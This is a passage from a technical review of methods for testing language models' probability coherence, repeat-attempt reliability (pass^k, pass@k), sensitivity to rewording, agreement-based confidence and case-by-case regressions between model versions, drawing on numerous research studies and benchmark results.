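| Average violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of s + n | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs that miss 1 by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Both statements above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Both statements below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

With the first-token readout, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, but with the verbalized readout it more often accepted both. The direction of the error changed with the readout, so much of the incoherence comes from how the evaluator extracts the probabilities. The verbalized readout's violations are rarer than Jev's but larger, so it scores better than Jev on one measure and worse on another.

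A word's probability can be especially misleading if it is read as the probability that the sentence is true. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model completing "A computer is not an". The model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because many other words fit equally well. Rescaling by the number of plausible continuations raises this to 0.58, while the rescaled probability of "airplane" after "A computer is an" is 0.001. A yes/no question avoids most of this problem. In the Qwen test, "yes" and "no" (or the option letters) together usually received over 95% of the probability, but they received less than 80% in 30% of the questions about "one of the other two" labels.

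A violation therefore shows that a model and a readout together produce contradictory numbers, but not necessarily that the model has contradictory beliefs. Even if it doesn't, a company whose software uses those numbers has a problem, and should run the test with the same readout as its software.

### Where the violations come from

The relations can also show which answers are biased. Exactly one of three labels applies to each case, so a coherent model's probabilities for the three single-label statements must average 1/3, whichever label is right. Jev's averaged 0.380, so the three added up to 1.14 on average, and their sum exceeded 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. This excess also accounts for most of Jev's negation violation, since its probabilities for "the label is not X" averaged close to the required 2/3.

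Qwen's first-token readout was too low on all three kinds of yes/no question, and lowest on the lists of alternatives. For the label "entailment", its average probability was 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for the negation, which add up to 0.53 instead of 1.

The two systems also failed on different cases. Jev's violations averaged 0.142 where its answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 where it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Qwen's violations were no smaller where it was confident. The two largely agreed on which labels were likely, but the sizes of their violations were only weakly correlated, at 0.18, so an evaluator can't reliably use one model's violations to predict another's.

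Other models can do much better on the negation test. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary probabilities. They also tested Qwen with its reasoning mode turned off, which may have worsened its results. But passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Jev's error was more than twice as large for three labels as for a statement and its negation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler predicted this pattern for human judgments in 1994.

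Coherence also doesn't make a model informative. A model that always answers 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X" satisfies every relation, much as a model that always reports the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated. Li and colleagues checked whether the models were informative by taking the label with the highest s as each model's answer. This answer matched the reference label in 63.8% of cases for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen.

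### Accurate, calibrated and still contradictory

Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always add up to one within a question. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, shows that using only this format does not ensure that probabilities agree between questions when a company's software works at more than one level of detail. One of Joy's datasets, CLINC150, contains customer requests with 150 specific purposes in ten broad categories. Joy asked Jev to choose among the purposes in one question and among the categories in another. A category's probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of its purposes.

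On the specific question, Jev was 91.0% accurate, with an expected calibration error of only 0.020. But its two sets of category probabilities differed by an average of 0.349 in total variation. This measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means the two sets agree fully and 1 means no category gets probability from both. Reordering the options changed Jev's specific probabilities by 0.062 on the same scale, and repeating the request changed them by 0.017, so neither explains the gap.

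For one request for help with an electricity bill, Jev gave a probability of 1.000 to the correct purpose, paying a bill. But when asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave zero to "banking", where the dataset puts bill payments. A program that chose the category first would have ruled out the right answer.

An ambiguous category name is as much a flaw in the question as in the model, and Joy warns that the instructions and the options changed together. Inconsistent probabilities harm an application in either case. Joy recalculated the probability of each specific purpose by multiplying its category's probability by its probability within that category. This lowered Jev's accuracy on CLINC150 from 91.0% to 68.1%, but raised the accuracy of Laya, an open-weight model of the same kind, from 23.1% to 44.4%. Developers can use coherence tests to detect that two routes to an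 answer disagree, but they need labelled cases to determine which route is better.

### Why confidence near 1 looks coherent

Matta and colleagues test coherence as part of C1, a set of measures that also covers calibration, discrimination and sensitivity to rewording. Their coherence tests use two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" Someone who answers correctly must know who directed the film and where that person was born. The confidence in the full answer should therefore equal the confidence in the first step multiplied by the confidence in the second step, given the first. It should also be no higher than the confidence in the second step once the director's name is supplied, a requirement they call entailment monotonicity.

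Researchers estimated the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, in several ways. The confidence the model stated broke monotonicity on 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% when confidence was measured as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The stated confidence also came close to satisfying the multiplication rule, with an average deviation of 0.060, compared with 0.257 for the sampled confidence.

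The stated confidence did well because it was nearly always close to 1. If a model gives 1.0 for both steps and 1.0 for the full question, it passes because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0, whether or not its answers are correct. Another test checks whether the probabilities of all the different possible answers to a single question add up to one. The model's stated confidences missed that total by 5.055 on average, because it produced several incompatible answers to the same question and gave each a confidence near 1. The sampled confidence passes that test automatically, because shares of 16 answers always add up to one. Each way of measuring confidence satisfies some relations trivially, so an evaluator should include at least one relation that the chosen method can fail.

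The 31% probably overestimates incoherence, partly because the test supplies the true answer to the first step, which may differ from the model's own answer. Suppose the director was Jones, but a model assigns 90% probability to Smith. If it has learned Smith's birthplace but not Jones's, it will assign a high probability to its answer when asked where the director was born, but not when asked where Jones was born. The test counts this as a violation, although the model is simply wrong about the director.

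Sampling noise adds more apparent violations. A model whose true rate of agreement is 70% on both questions breaks no rule, but with 16 samples of each, the full question will show the higher agreement about 42% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that noise does not explain their results, since more samples made violations larger, but they tested this only on reworded questions. Measuring how many violations noise alone would produce on the two-step questions would show how much of the 31% is real.

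Their results are mixed on their other suggestion, that calibration and coherence are independent because methods that reduce calibration error leave violations unchanged. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step lowered both its calibration error, from 0.271 to 0.212, and its deviation from the multiplication rule, from 0.244 to 0.144. Of two 70B models, the one with additional training on human feedback was better calibrated but deviated more from the rule. Improving one property may not improve the other, so both need testing.

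### Adding up the possibilities

A fairer test of the two-step question would consider every possible director, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. This is the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z is true, then for any event X:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests the law of total probability on seven recent models. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table gives each source's record. The model must estimate the probability of closure. In separate requests, it also estimates the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These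 combine to 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct answer when the model is asked directly for the probability of closure.

Potash measures the gap between the direct and the combined answer in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. A gap could result from unstable answers or from a lasting contradiction. To separate these, Potash asked some items in three wordings:

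persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over the three wordings)² − σ²/3

Here σ² is the variance of the gap between wordings of one item. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance, and the formula removes this remaining third.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings (σ) | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
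| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, so a few large contradictions can make it exceed the average gap, as happened with DeepSeek.)

The two best models contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap but probably need different fixes. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. The two models' intervals overlap, so this difference is uncertain. Almost every model passed the simpler tests, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to one, so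 those tests alone would have missed the contradictions. A model's answers were neither more nor less coherent under the wording that drew more reasoning from it.

Potash's items have known answers, so the size of a contradiction can be compared with the error in each case. Within each model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error of those with a gap of at most 0.1, though GPT and Opus had only two and four such large-gap answers, respectively. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right. A company could use the gap to select answers for human review without labels. However, the combined answer is not reliably better than the direct one. Among answers with large gaps, it was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

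The law of total probability also applies to estimates about populations. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of people under 50 support a policy and 45% of older people do. If 60% of the population is under 50, these estimates imply total support of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. If the model's direct estimate for the whole population is 50%, its estimates are inconsistent by ten percentage points. Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, divided populations into smaller and smaller groups and found widespread violations of the law in leading models.

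When Wolf and colleagues had models answer as members of particular groups, totals built from small groups often matched human data better than direct estimates did. They call this the macro fallacy and suggest that models have information about subgroups that they don't use when asked about the whole. The advantage does not hold on every task; in Potash's test, the combined answer was closer to the truth on fewer than half of the items for every model.

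### Contradictions from reasonable estimates

A model can contradict itself even if each answer is a sensible guess. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of census tracts in the Chicago area and, separately, of the smaller block groups that make up each tract. The block group populations should add up to the tract's population. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the median discrepancy was 12.0%, whereas random variation alone would produce about 5% to 6%. More reasoning made its answers more repeatable but no more consistent with each other.

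Shah and colleagues trace the discrepancy to shrinkage, the pulling of an uncertain estimate towards a typical value. Suppose a model estimates about 1,300 people for every block group and about 3,900 for every tract. The block group estimates then add up to about 2,600 in a tract with two block groups, which is too low, and about 6,500 in a tract with five, which is too high. Statistical regressions that estimated one area at a time showed the same pattern, even though they were fitted to real data. Shrinkage is a sound way to reduce error on a single uncertain quantity, but the estimates don't add up because each is made separately.

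This gives developers a reason to repair the numbers after the model has produced them. Shah and colleagues averaged the model's direct estimate for each tract with the sum of its estimates for the tract's parts, then scaled the parts to match. This reduced the error for tracts in every setting they tried. When they asked for a tract and all its block groups in one request, the answers added up, but the estimates for block groups usually became less accurate. Estimates made by multiplying land area by the county's average population density also added up perfectly, but their median error for tracts was 62%, compared with 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

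### Proving miscalibration without labels

The average size of a model's contradictions does not measure its miscalibration, as Kato's example of a calibrated but incoherent predictor shows. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases. The predictor assigns it a probability of 1 whenever it will happen and 0 whenever it won't, but always assigns 0.5 to its negation. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet each pair adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

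Calibration does require coherence on average, which can be checked without labels. Jev gave single-label statements an average probability of 0.380, but exactly a third of them had to be true, so it was miscalibrated on those statements by at least 0.047 on average. A calibration test of its multiple-choice answers would not reveal this bias, because the probabilities it gives the options always add up to one.

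Kato extends the idea to a general method, based on a bettor who trades against the model without ever seeing an outcome. Let Fᵢ be the model's probability for question i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the answer to that question is yes and 0 if it is no. The bettor chooses a stake uᵢ between −1 and 1 for each question, and the questions have fixed weights wᵢ that add up to one. The profit that the bettor can count on in one case is:

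guaranteed profit = minimum over possible outcomes of Σ wᵢ uᵢ (Fᵢ − zᵢ)

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the profit with equal weights and stakes of 1 is 0.15 whichever is true. When each stake depends only on the model's answer to that question, the average guaranteed profit over all cases is a lower bound on the model's calibration error, averaged over the questions with the same weights. Kato calls this bound a certificate.

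Without the restriction on the stakes, a bettor's average winnings can exceed the calibration error that can be proved. Suppose a model's answers to a claim and its negation are (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), each in a quarter of cases. A bettor who sees both answers before choosing the stakes can earn 3/16 on average, which is also the average distance of the answers from coherence. But the calibration error of the separate questions is only certain to be at least 1/16, so reporting the average distance as miscalibration would give a figure three times the provable minimum.

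The best possible bound can also jump when the model's answers change very slightly, for example when a company rounds them to two decimals. Kato therefore limits how quickly a stake may change as the model's answer changes, which gives a smaller but stable bound. In a study with a plan fixed in advance, Kato applied this method to four predictors, including Jev, on two datasets. After a pilot, one of the eight combinations did not meet the criterion for further testing. The other seven produced positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194.

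A positive certificate applies to the whole set of questions and in general doesn't show which one the model got wrong. A certificate of zero means only that the test found no proof of miscalibration. A model whose answers are always coherent gets zero even if those answers have nothing to do with the truth.

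## Testing whether the same question gets the same answer

Coherence tests compare a model's answers to different questions about one case. An evaluator can also test consistency by asking one question several times and checking whether the answer stays the same. Repeating the question word for word measures random variation. Rewording it without changing its meaning adds the effect of the wording. An evaluator who wants to know how much wording matters has to run both tests, because the repeats show how much the answers vary without any rewording.

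### Repeating an identical request

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, instructions, tools and time limit that the deployed system will use.
2. Use the deployed system's sampling settings as well.
3. Start every attempt from the same state, with no memory of earlier attempts.
4. Choose the number of attempts in advance.
5. Grade every attempt by the same rule, and decide beforehand how to count a refusal.

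Setting the temperature to zero does not make a hosted model's answers fully repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and their agents still succeeded on some attempts at the same task and failed on others. They attribute this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to servers that group requests differently from moment to moment. They also warn that if an agent needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, testing it at zero may make it look more reliable than it will be in use.

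Agents change their surroundings, so the third step takes more work when testing them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and booking changes, and gave each attempt a fresh copy of the database. A second language model played the customer. Its replies can also vary, so they may cause some of the variation in such a test.

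The number of attempts needed depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If a system succeeds on all n attempts at one case, its true success rate could be as low as 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. That is 55% after five successes, 86% after 20 and 94% after 50. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 99%. Five attempts per case can be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of cases, but not to estimate the success rate on any one case precisely.

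The fifth step matters because a refusal can be a good result. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, though most benchmarks score this as a failure.

### Measures of repeated success

Two measures have become standard for repeated attempts. For a case with success rate p, pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does:

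pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The evaluator doesn't know p and has only c successes in n attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use the usual estimates, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With five successes in six attempts, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four qualify, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%. That method overestimates pass^4 on average, because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the fourth power more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it. The evaluator averages the formula's estimates over all cases.

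Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score, (2p − 1)², measures something else. Two attempts at a case disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a little algebra gives:

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 2 × (chance that two attempts disagree)

The score is 1 if the attempts always agree and 0 if success is a coin flip. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so evaluators need to report the score next to accuracy. Using few attempts inflates the score, which an evaluator can correct by counting the pairs of attempts that disagree. With four successes in five attempts, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the corrected score is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, whereas the original formula gives 0.36.

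### How the score falls as attempts are added

The following table shows pass^k for three imaginary systems that each succeed on 95% of single attempts:

| k | 95% on every case | Always succeeds on 90% of cases, 50% on the rest | Always succeeds on 95% of cases, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 90.6% | 95% |
| 8 | 66% | 90.0% | 95% |
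| 16 | 44% | 90.0% | 95% |

A pass^k score is hard to interpret unless the report states k. Claude Opus 5 reached a pass^3 of 78.8% on 17 programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), and a pass^20 of 47.5% on the business tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues. These two scores cannot show which kind of work the model does more reliably, because the first requires three successes and the second requires 20.

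With k held fixed, the measure separates systems that look similar on a single attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks:

| Model | Single attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus leads Kimi by 9 points on a single attempt and by 30 points when all 20 attempts must succeed. If Opus had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so it must solve a large set of tasks nearly every time. Qwen solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only about one task in nine on all 20 attempts.

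The model that succeeds more often overall can also be the one that succeeds consistently on fewer tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra on 36. But Astra earned it on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus for only nine. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 varied more between runs of the same task than any other model, but its total score was the most stable because higher scores on some tasks offset lower scores on others.

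### The reliability gap

The difference between success on at least one attempt and success on all of them is often called the reliability gap. Kelly and colleagues measured it on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran 18 models six times on each prompt. From these runs, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each prompt in a family four times. The five best models answered 96–98% of single prompts correctly and could solve every family at least once, but they would get all 16 answers right for an estimated 85.8% of families on average.

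This result is better than it may look, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each prompt right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some families. The test also includes only prompts that at least one model failed during development, so the results do not describe easy tasks in general. People also made mistakes. Four people each tried the first prompt of every family, and all four were right on 63% of those prompts.

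Grading errors accumulate just as real failures do. A check of the answers marked wrong in the study found that about 3% might be right, or only 0.3% of all attempts. If such errors were spread evenly across attempts, they would still affect nearly 5% of the sets of 16. They probably cluster on a few ambiguous prompts, which would make the effect smaller, but anyone who reports pass^k for a large k should check the failed cases by hand.

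The gap also widens as k grows, because the chance of at least one correct answer rises while the chance that all k are correct falls. On multiple-choice questions, guessing can produce most of the rise. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Two gaps are comparable only if they were measured with the same k and the same kind of answer.

A large drop in performance does not always come from inconsistency. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks and on the same tasks with added hazards. For each of the 13 models that made four attempts per task, the hazards caused more tasks to fail every time than to fail only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 93% of ordinary tasks in one attempt but on only 44% of the hazardous versions, even counting the best of four attempts at each, so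 retrying would not have closed the gap.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

A test with reworded questions needs proof that the rewordings ask the same thing. Faghih and colleagues, whose mismatch rates appeared in the first section, used this procedure:

1. Have a language model write several rewordings of each question, varying the sentence structure or the tone.
2. Discard any that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
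3. Ask a language model whether the two versions ask for exactly the same information.
4. Check with a separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, that each version implies the other.
5. Have people check a sample of the pairs that remain.
6. Collect the model's answers at temperature zero, and grade them all by the same rule.

For the fifth step, five people judged about 1,250 pairs. Their agreement with the automatic verdicts ranged from 92.4% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, to 98.0% on TruthfulQA. On the factual benchmarks, four language models graded each answer, and the authors accepted a grade only if at least three of the four models, including the two stronger ones, agreed on it.

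Rewording a question can easily change its meaning by accident. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded their tasks, but they don't describe checking that the meaning stayed the same. One task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which removes the reasoning the question was meant to test. Another rewording changes a passenger's three checked bags to three bags "with me", which an airline might treat as hand luggage.

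A few faulty rewordings can badly distort the strictest measure, success on all versions. GSM8K questions had about eight rewordings each. If a random 7.6% of the rewordings changed the question, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty version.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which kept a rewording only if GPT-5 agreed that it meant the same as the original. They conclude that their findings hold. This is right for the weaker models, as GPT-3.5's mismatch rate stayed at about 13%. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faulty rewordings may therefore have caused much of the stronger models' small inconsistency.

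With N cases, let yᵢⱼ be the label of the answer to version j of case i, where version 0 is the original, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. The main measures are:

mismatch rate = share of cases where yᵢ₀ differs from the most common label for case i

share with conflicting answers = share of cases where yᵢⱼ takes at least two values

success on all versions = (1/N) Σ minⱼ xᵢⱼ

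success on at least one version = (1/N) Σ maxⱼ xᵢⱼ

Each of the last three measures depends on the number of versions, just as pass^k depends on k. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, and its errors are purely random. With nine versions of each question, 37% of questions will get conflicting answers, even though the wording has no effect.

Repeated requests make it possible to remove this random part. Suppose a model's success rate on a case is p with one wording and q with another. Answers to the two wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between wordings leaves exactly:

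effect of wording = (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the two wordings disagree 42% of the time. Repeats of a single wording disagree 33% of the time on average, so the change of wording adds only 9 percentage points. Averaging this difference over cases gives an estimate for the whole benchmark, which requires only two attempts at each wording.

Faghih and colleagues do not report repeating identical requests. They relied on temperature zero to remove randomness, but it does not remove all of it for models behind a commercial service. Some of the inconsistency they measured in the GPT models may therefore be random.

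### What rewording changed

The study used SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two mathematical benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. The average accuracy of the 13 models usually moved by less than five points, but many individual answers changed:

| | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen-2.5 7B, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% |
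| Accuracy, majority vote | 38.4% | 75.1% | 16.9% | 0.3% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 9.1% | 23.1% | 1.8% |
| Conflicting answers | 29.7% | 21.0% | 39.2% | 5.0% |
| Right on all versions | 25.0% | 58.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Right on at least one | 49.2% | 85.7% | 37.4% | 1.5% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed when the questions were reworded, because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The published rates imply that, across 1,040 questions, it lost about 45 correct answers and gained about 46. On about 54 other questions, it switched between a wrong answer and no answer. The small Qwen-3 model lost about 22 correct answers and gained about 22 across 385 questions.

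Qwen-2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate of any model on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 97% of the questions. An evaluator who ranked the models by consistency alone would have put it first.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped on average, but not on every benchmark. For Qwen-3 8B, reasoning cut the mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but raised it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model doesn't have.

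The same pattern appears in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. A hospital that relied on the accuracy figure would not know that two doctors who worded the same question differently could get different answers about the same slide.

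Faghih and colleagues also tested a fix in which the model rewords the question before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, though some did so mainly because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no change in wrong answers.

### Two years of agents

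Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but they used only those that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They ran each model five times on each task, and also tested it with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats.

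They computed twelve metrics. Four cover consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes the same mix of actions, takes them in the same order, and uses similar resources. Three cover robustness to the disturbances, three cover the quality of the agent's stated confidence, and two cover safety. The overall score is the average of the consistency, robustness and confidence scores.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The authors suggest this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

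The trend may look flatter than it is for two reasons. First, most models already handled tool failures and changed formats almost perfectly, leaving little room to improve on those parts of the score. Second, outcome consistency is high for agents that nearly always fail as well as for those that nearly always succeed. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50% on every task, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. The paper notes this effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

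Their measure of sensitivity to wording also has a weakness. It divides average accuracy on the reworded tasks by average accuracy on the originals, so it can miss conflicting answers to individual questions. By this measure, GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA would score about 0.98 out of 1, even though 29.7% of the questions had conflicting answers. The case-by-case measures above avoid this problem and need no extra data.

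The newest models in the study date from spring 2026. The later results from business tasks and software engineering suggest that stronger models still fail to repeat many of their successes. But those results come from different tasks, so they cannot directly extend the trend.

### Consistently wrong answers

A model can give the same wrong answer 50 times. This matters because many systems ask a model several times, or ask several models, and trust the answer if most of the replies match.

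Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with the help of 53 graduate students. Each student put a set of questions to two models, or to one model with two kinds of prompt, and collected 50 answers to every question. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and treated it as the model's confidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version compared as follows:

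| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 82% | 89% |
| Most common answer is right | 52% | 48% |
| Calibration error | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Results with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Share of those that are wrong | 36% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers and had the worst calibration of any model or prompt tested on these questions. A system that accepted its answers whenever at least 80% of them matched would have been wrong almost half the time. For every model, though, answers were somewhat more likely to be right when agreement was higher.

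These are old models, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 94% and was right on 58% of questions. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions and asked again. GPT-4.1 chose the same content for only 56% of the questions, and the smaller model for 35%. Both avoided option D, whatever it contained. Repeating the identical request could not reveal this because the options stayed in the same order.

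Asking a different company's model the same question is a weaker check than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would produce about five such matches. Some of the matches may be due to mistakes in the benchmark. On one question, all four models in the comparison chose D, although the answer key gives B. But shared training data could also lead models to the same error, and an evaluator who sees only their answers cannot tell which explanation is right.

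An evaluator needs labelled cases to tell whether a consistent model is right, and can use the labels to sort cases by how often the model is right. GPT-4.1 was right on every version of 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions, on some versions of 24.2%, and on none of 50.8%. Retries or a majority vote can help only with the questions it sometimes answered correctly. A test of consistency alone would count most of the questions it never answered correctly as successes.

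Agreement between answers can still save money. In Ding's data, a system that stopped sampling once the answers clearly converged used 60% fewer samples, and its majority answers were wrong no more often than with all 50.

### When variation is useful

Some applications need variation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They advise users to drop or reweight metrics that conflict with the tool's purpose. Variation in how an agent works can also help it get around obstacles, even when the result must stay the same.

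Variation also helps anyone who can check the results easily. A programmer with good automatic tests can run Claude Opus 5.5 several times and keep a solution that passes. Given the results above, that programmer would be right to prefer it to GPT-6 Astra. Developers can use variation in training too. Milletarì and Kundu note that a high pass@k reveals solutions that a model can already produce, but not reliably, and that further training could make these solutions more likely. They add that pass@k does not predict how well the model will do after that training.

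These arguments limit what should stay constant, but consistency still needs testing. A tool that suggests product names should offer different names each time, but every name should follow an instruction to avoid existing trademarks. The evaluator can let the names vary and apply pass^k only to whether they follow the instruction. The score required depends on whether a person reviews the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone.

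## Comparing two model versions case by case

Repeated attempts show how reliably one version of a system handles each case. When the developer replaces that version, users also need to know which cases the new one handles worse. An evaluator can identify them by running both versions on the same cases and comparing the two results for each case.

### Counting what an update fixes and breaks

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. The new version loses 60 of those and gains 80 that the old one got wrong:

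| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on the 1,000 cases. The new version fails 60 cases that the old version got right, which are called negative flips, and gets 80 cases right that the old version failed. Churn counts changes in both directions, so it is 140 cases, or 14%. An update that gained 20 cases and lost none would produce the same two accuracy scores.

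Researchers divide the number of negative flips by different totals. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all cases, which gives 6% here. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) divides by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. The second figure is more useful to someone who relies on cases that work today. The two rates can differ widely when the old version is weak. If it had got only 200 cases right and the new version got 60 of them wrong, the rates would be 6% and 30%.

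Irankhah and Arif studied updates to search systems that find passages for a language model to read. They replaced BM25, which matches keywords, with newer methods such as E5, which compares numerical representations of meaning. On 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, BM25 put a relevant passage among its top ten results for 1,600 questions, and E5 did so for 2,959. E5 gained 1,422 questions but failed on 63 where BM25 had succeeded, or 3.9% of BM25's successes. When only the first result counted, E5 still had a large net gain, but it lost 28.6% of BM25's successes.

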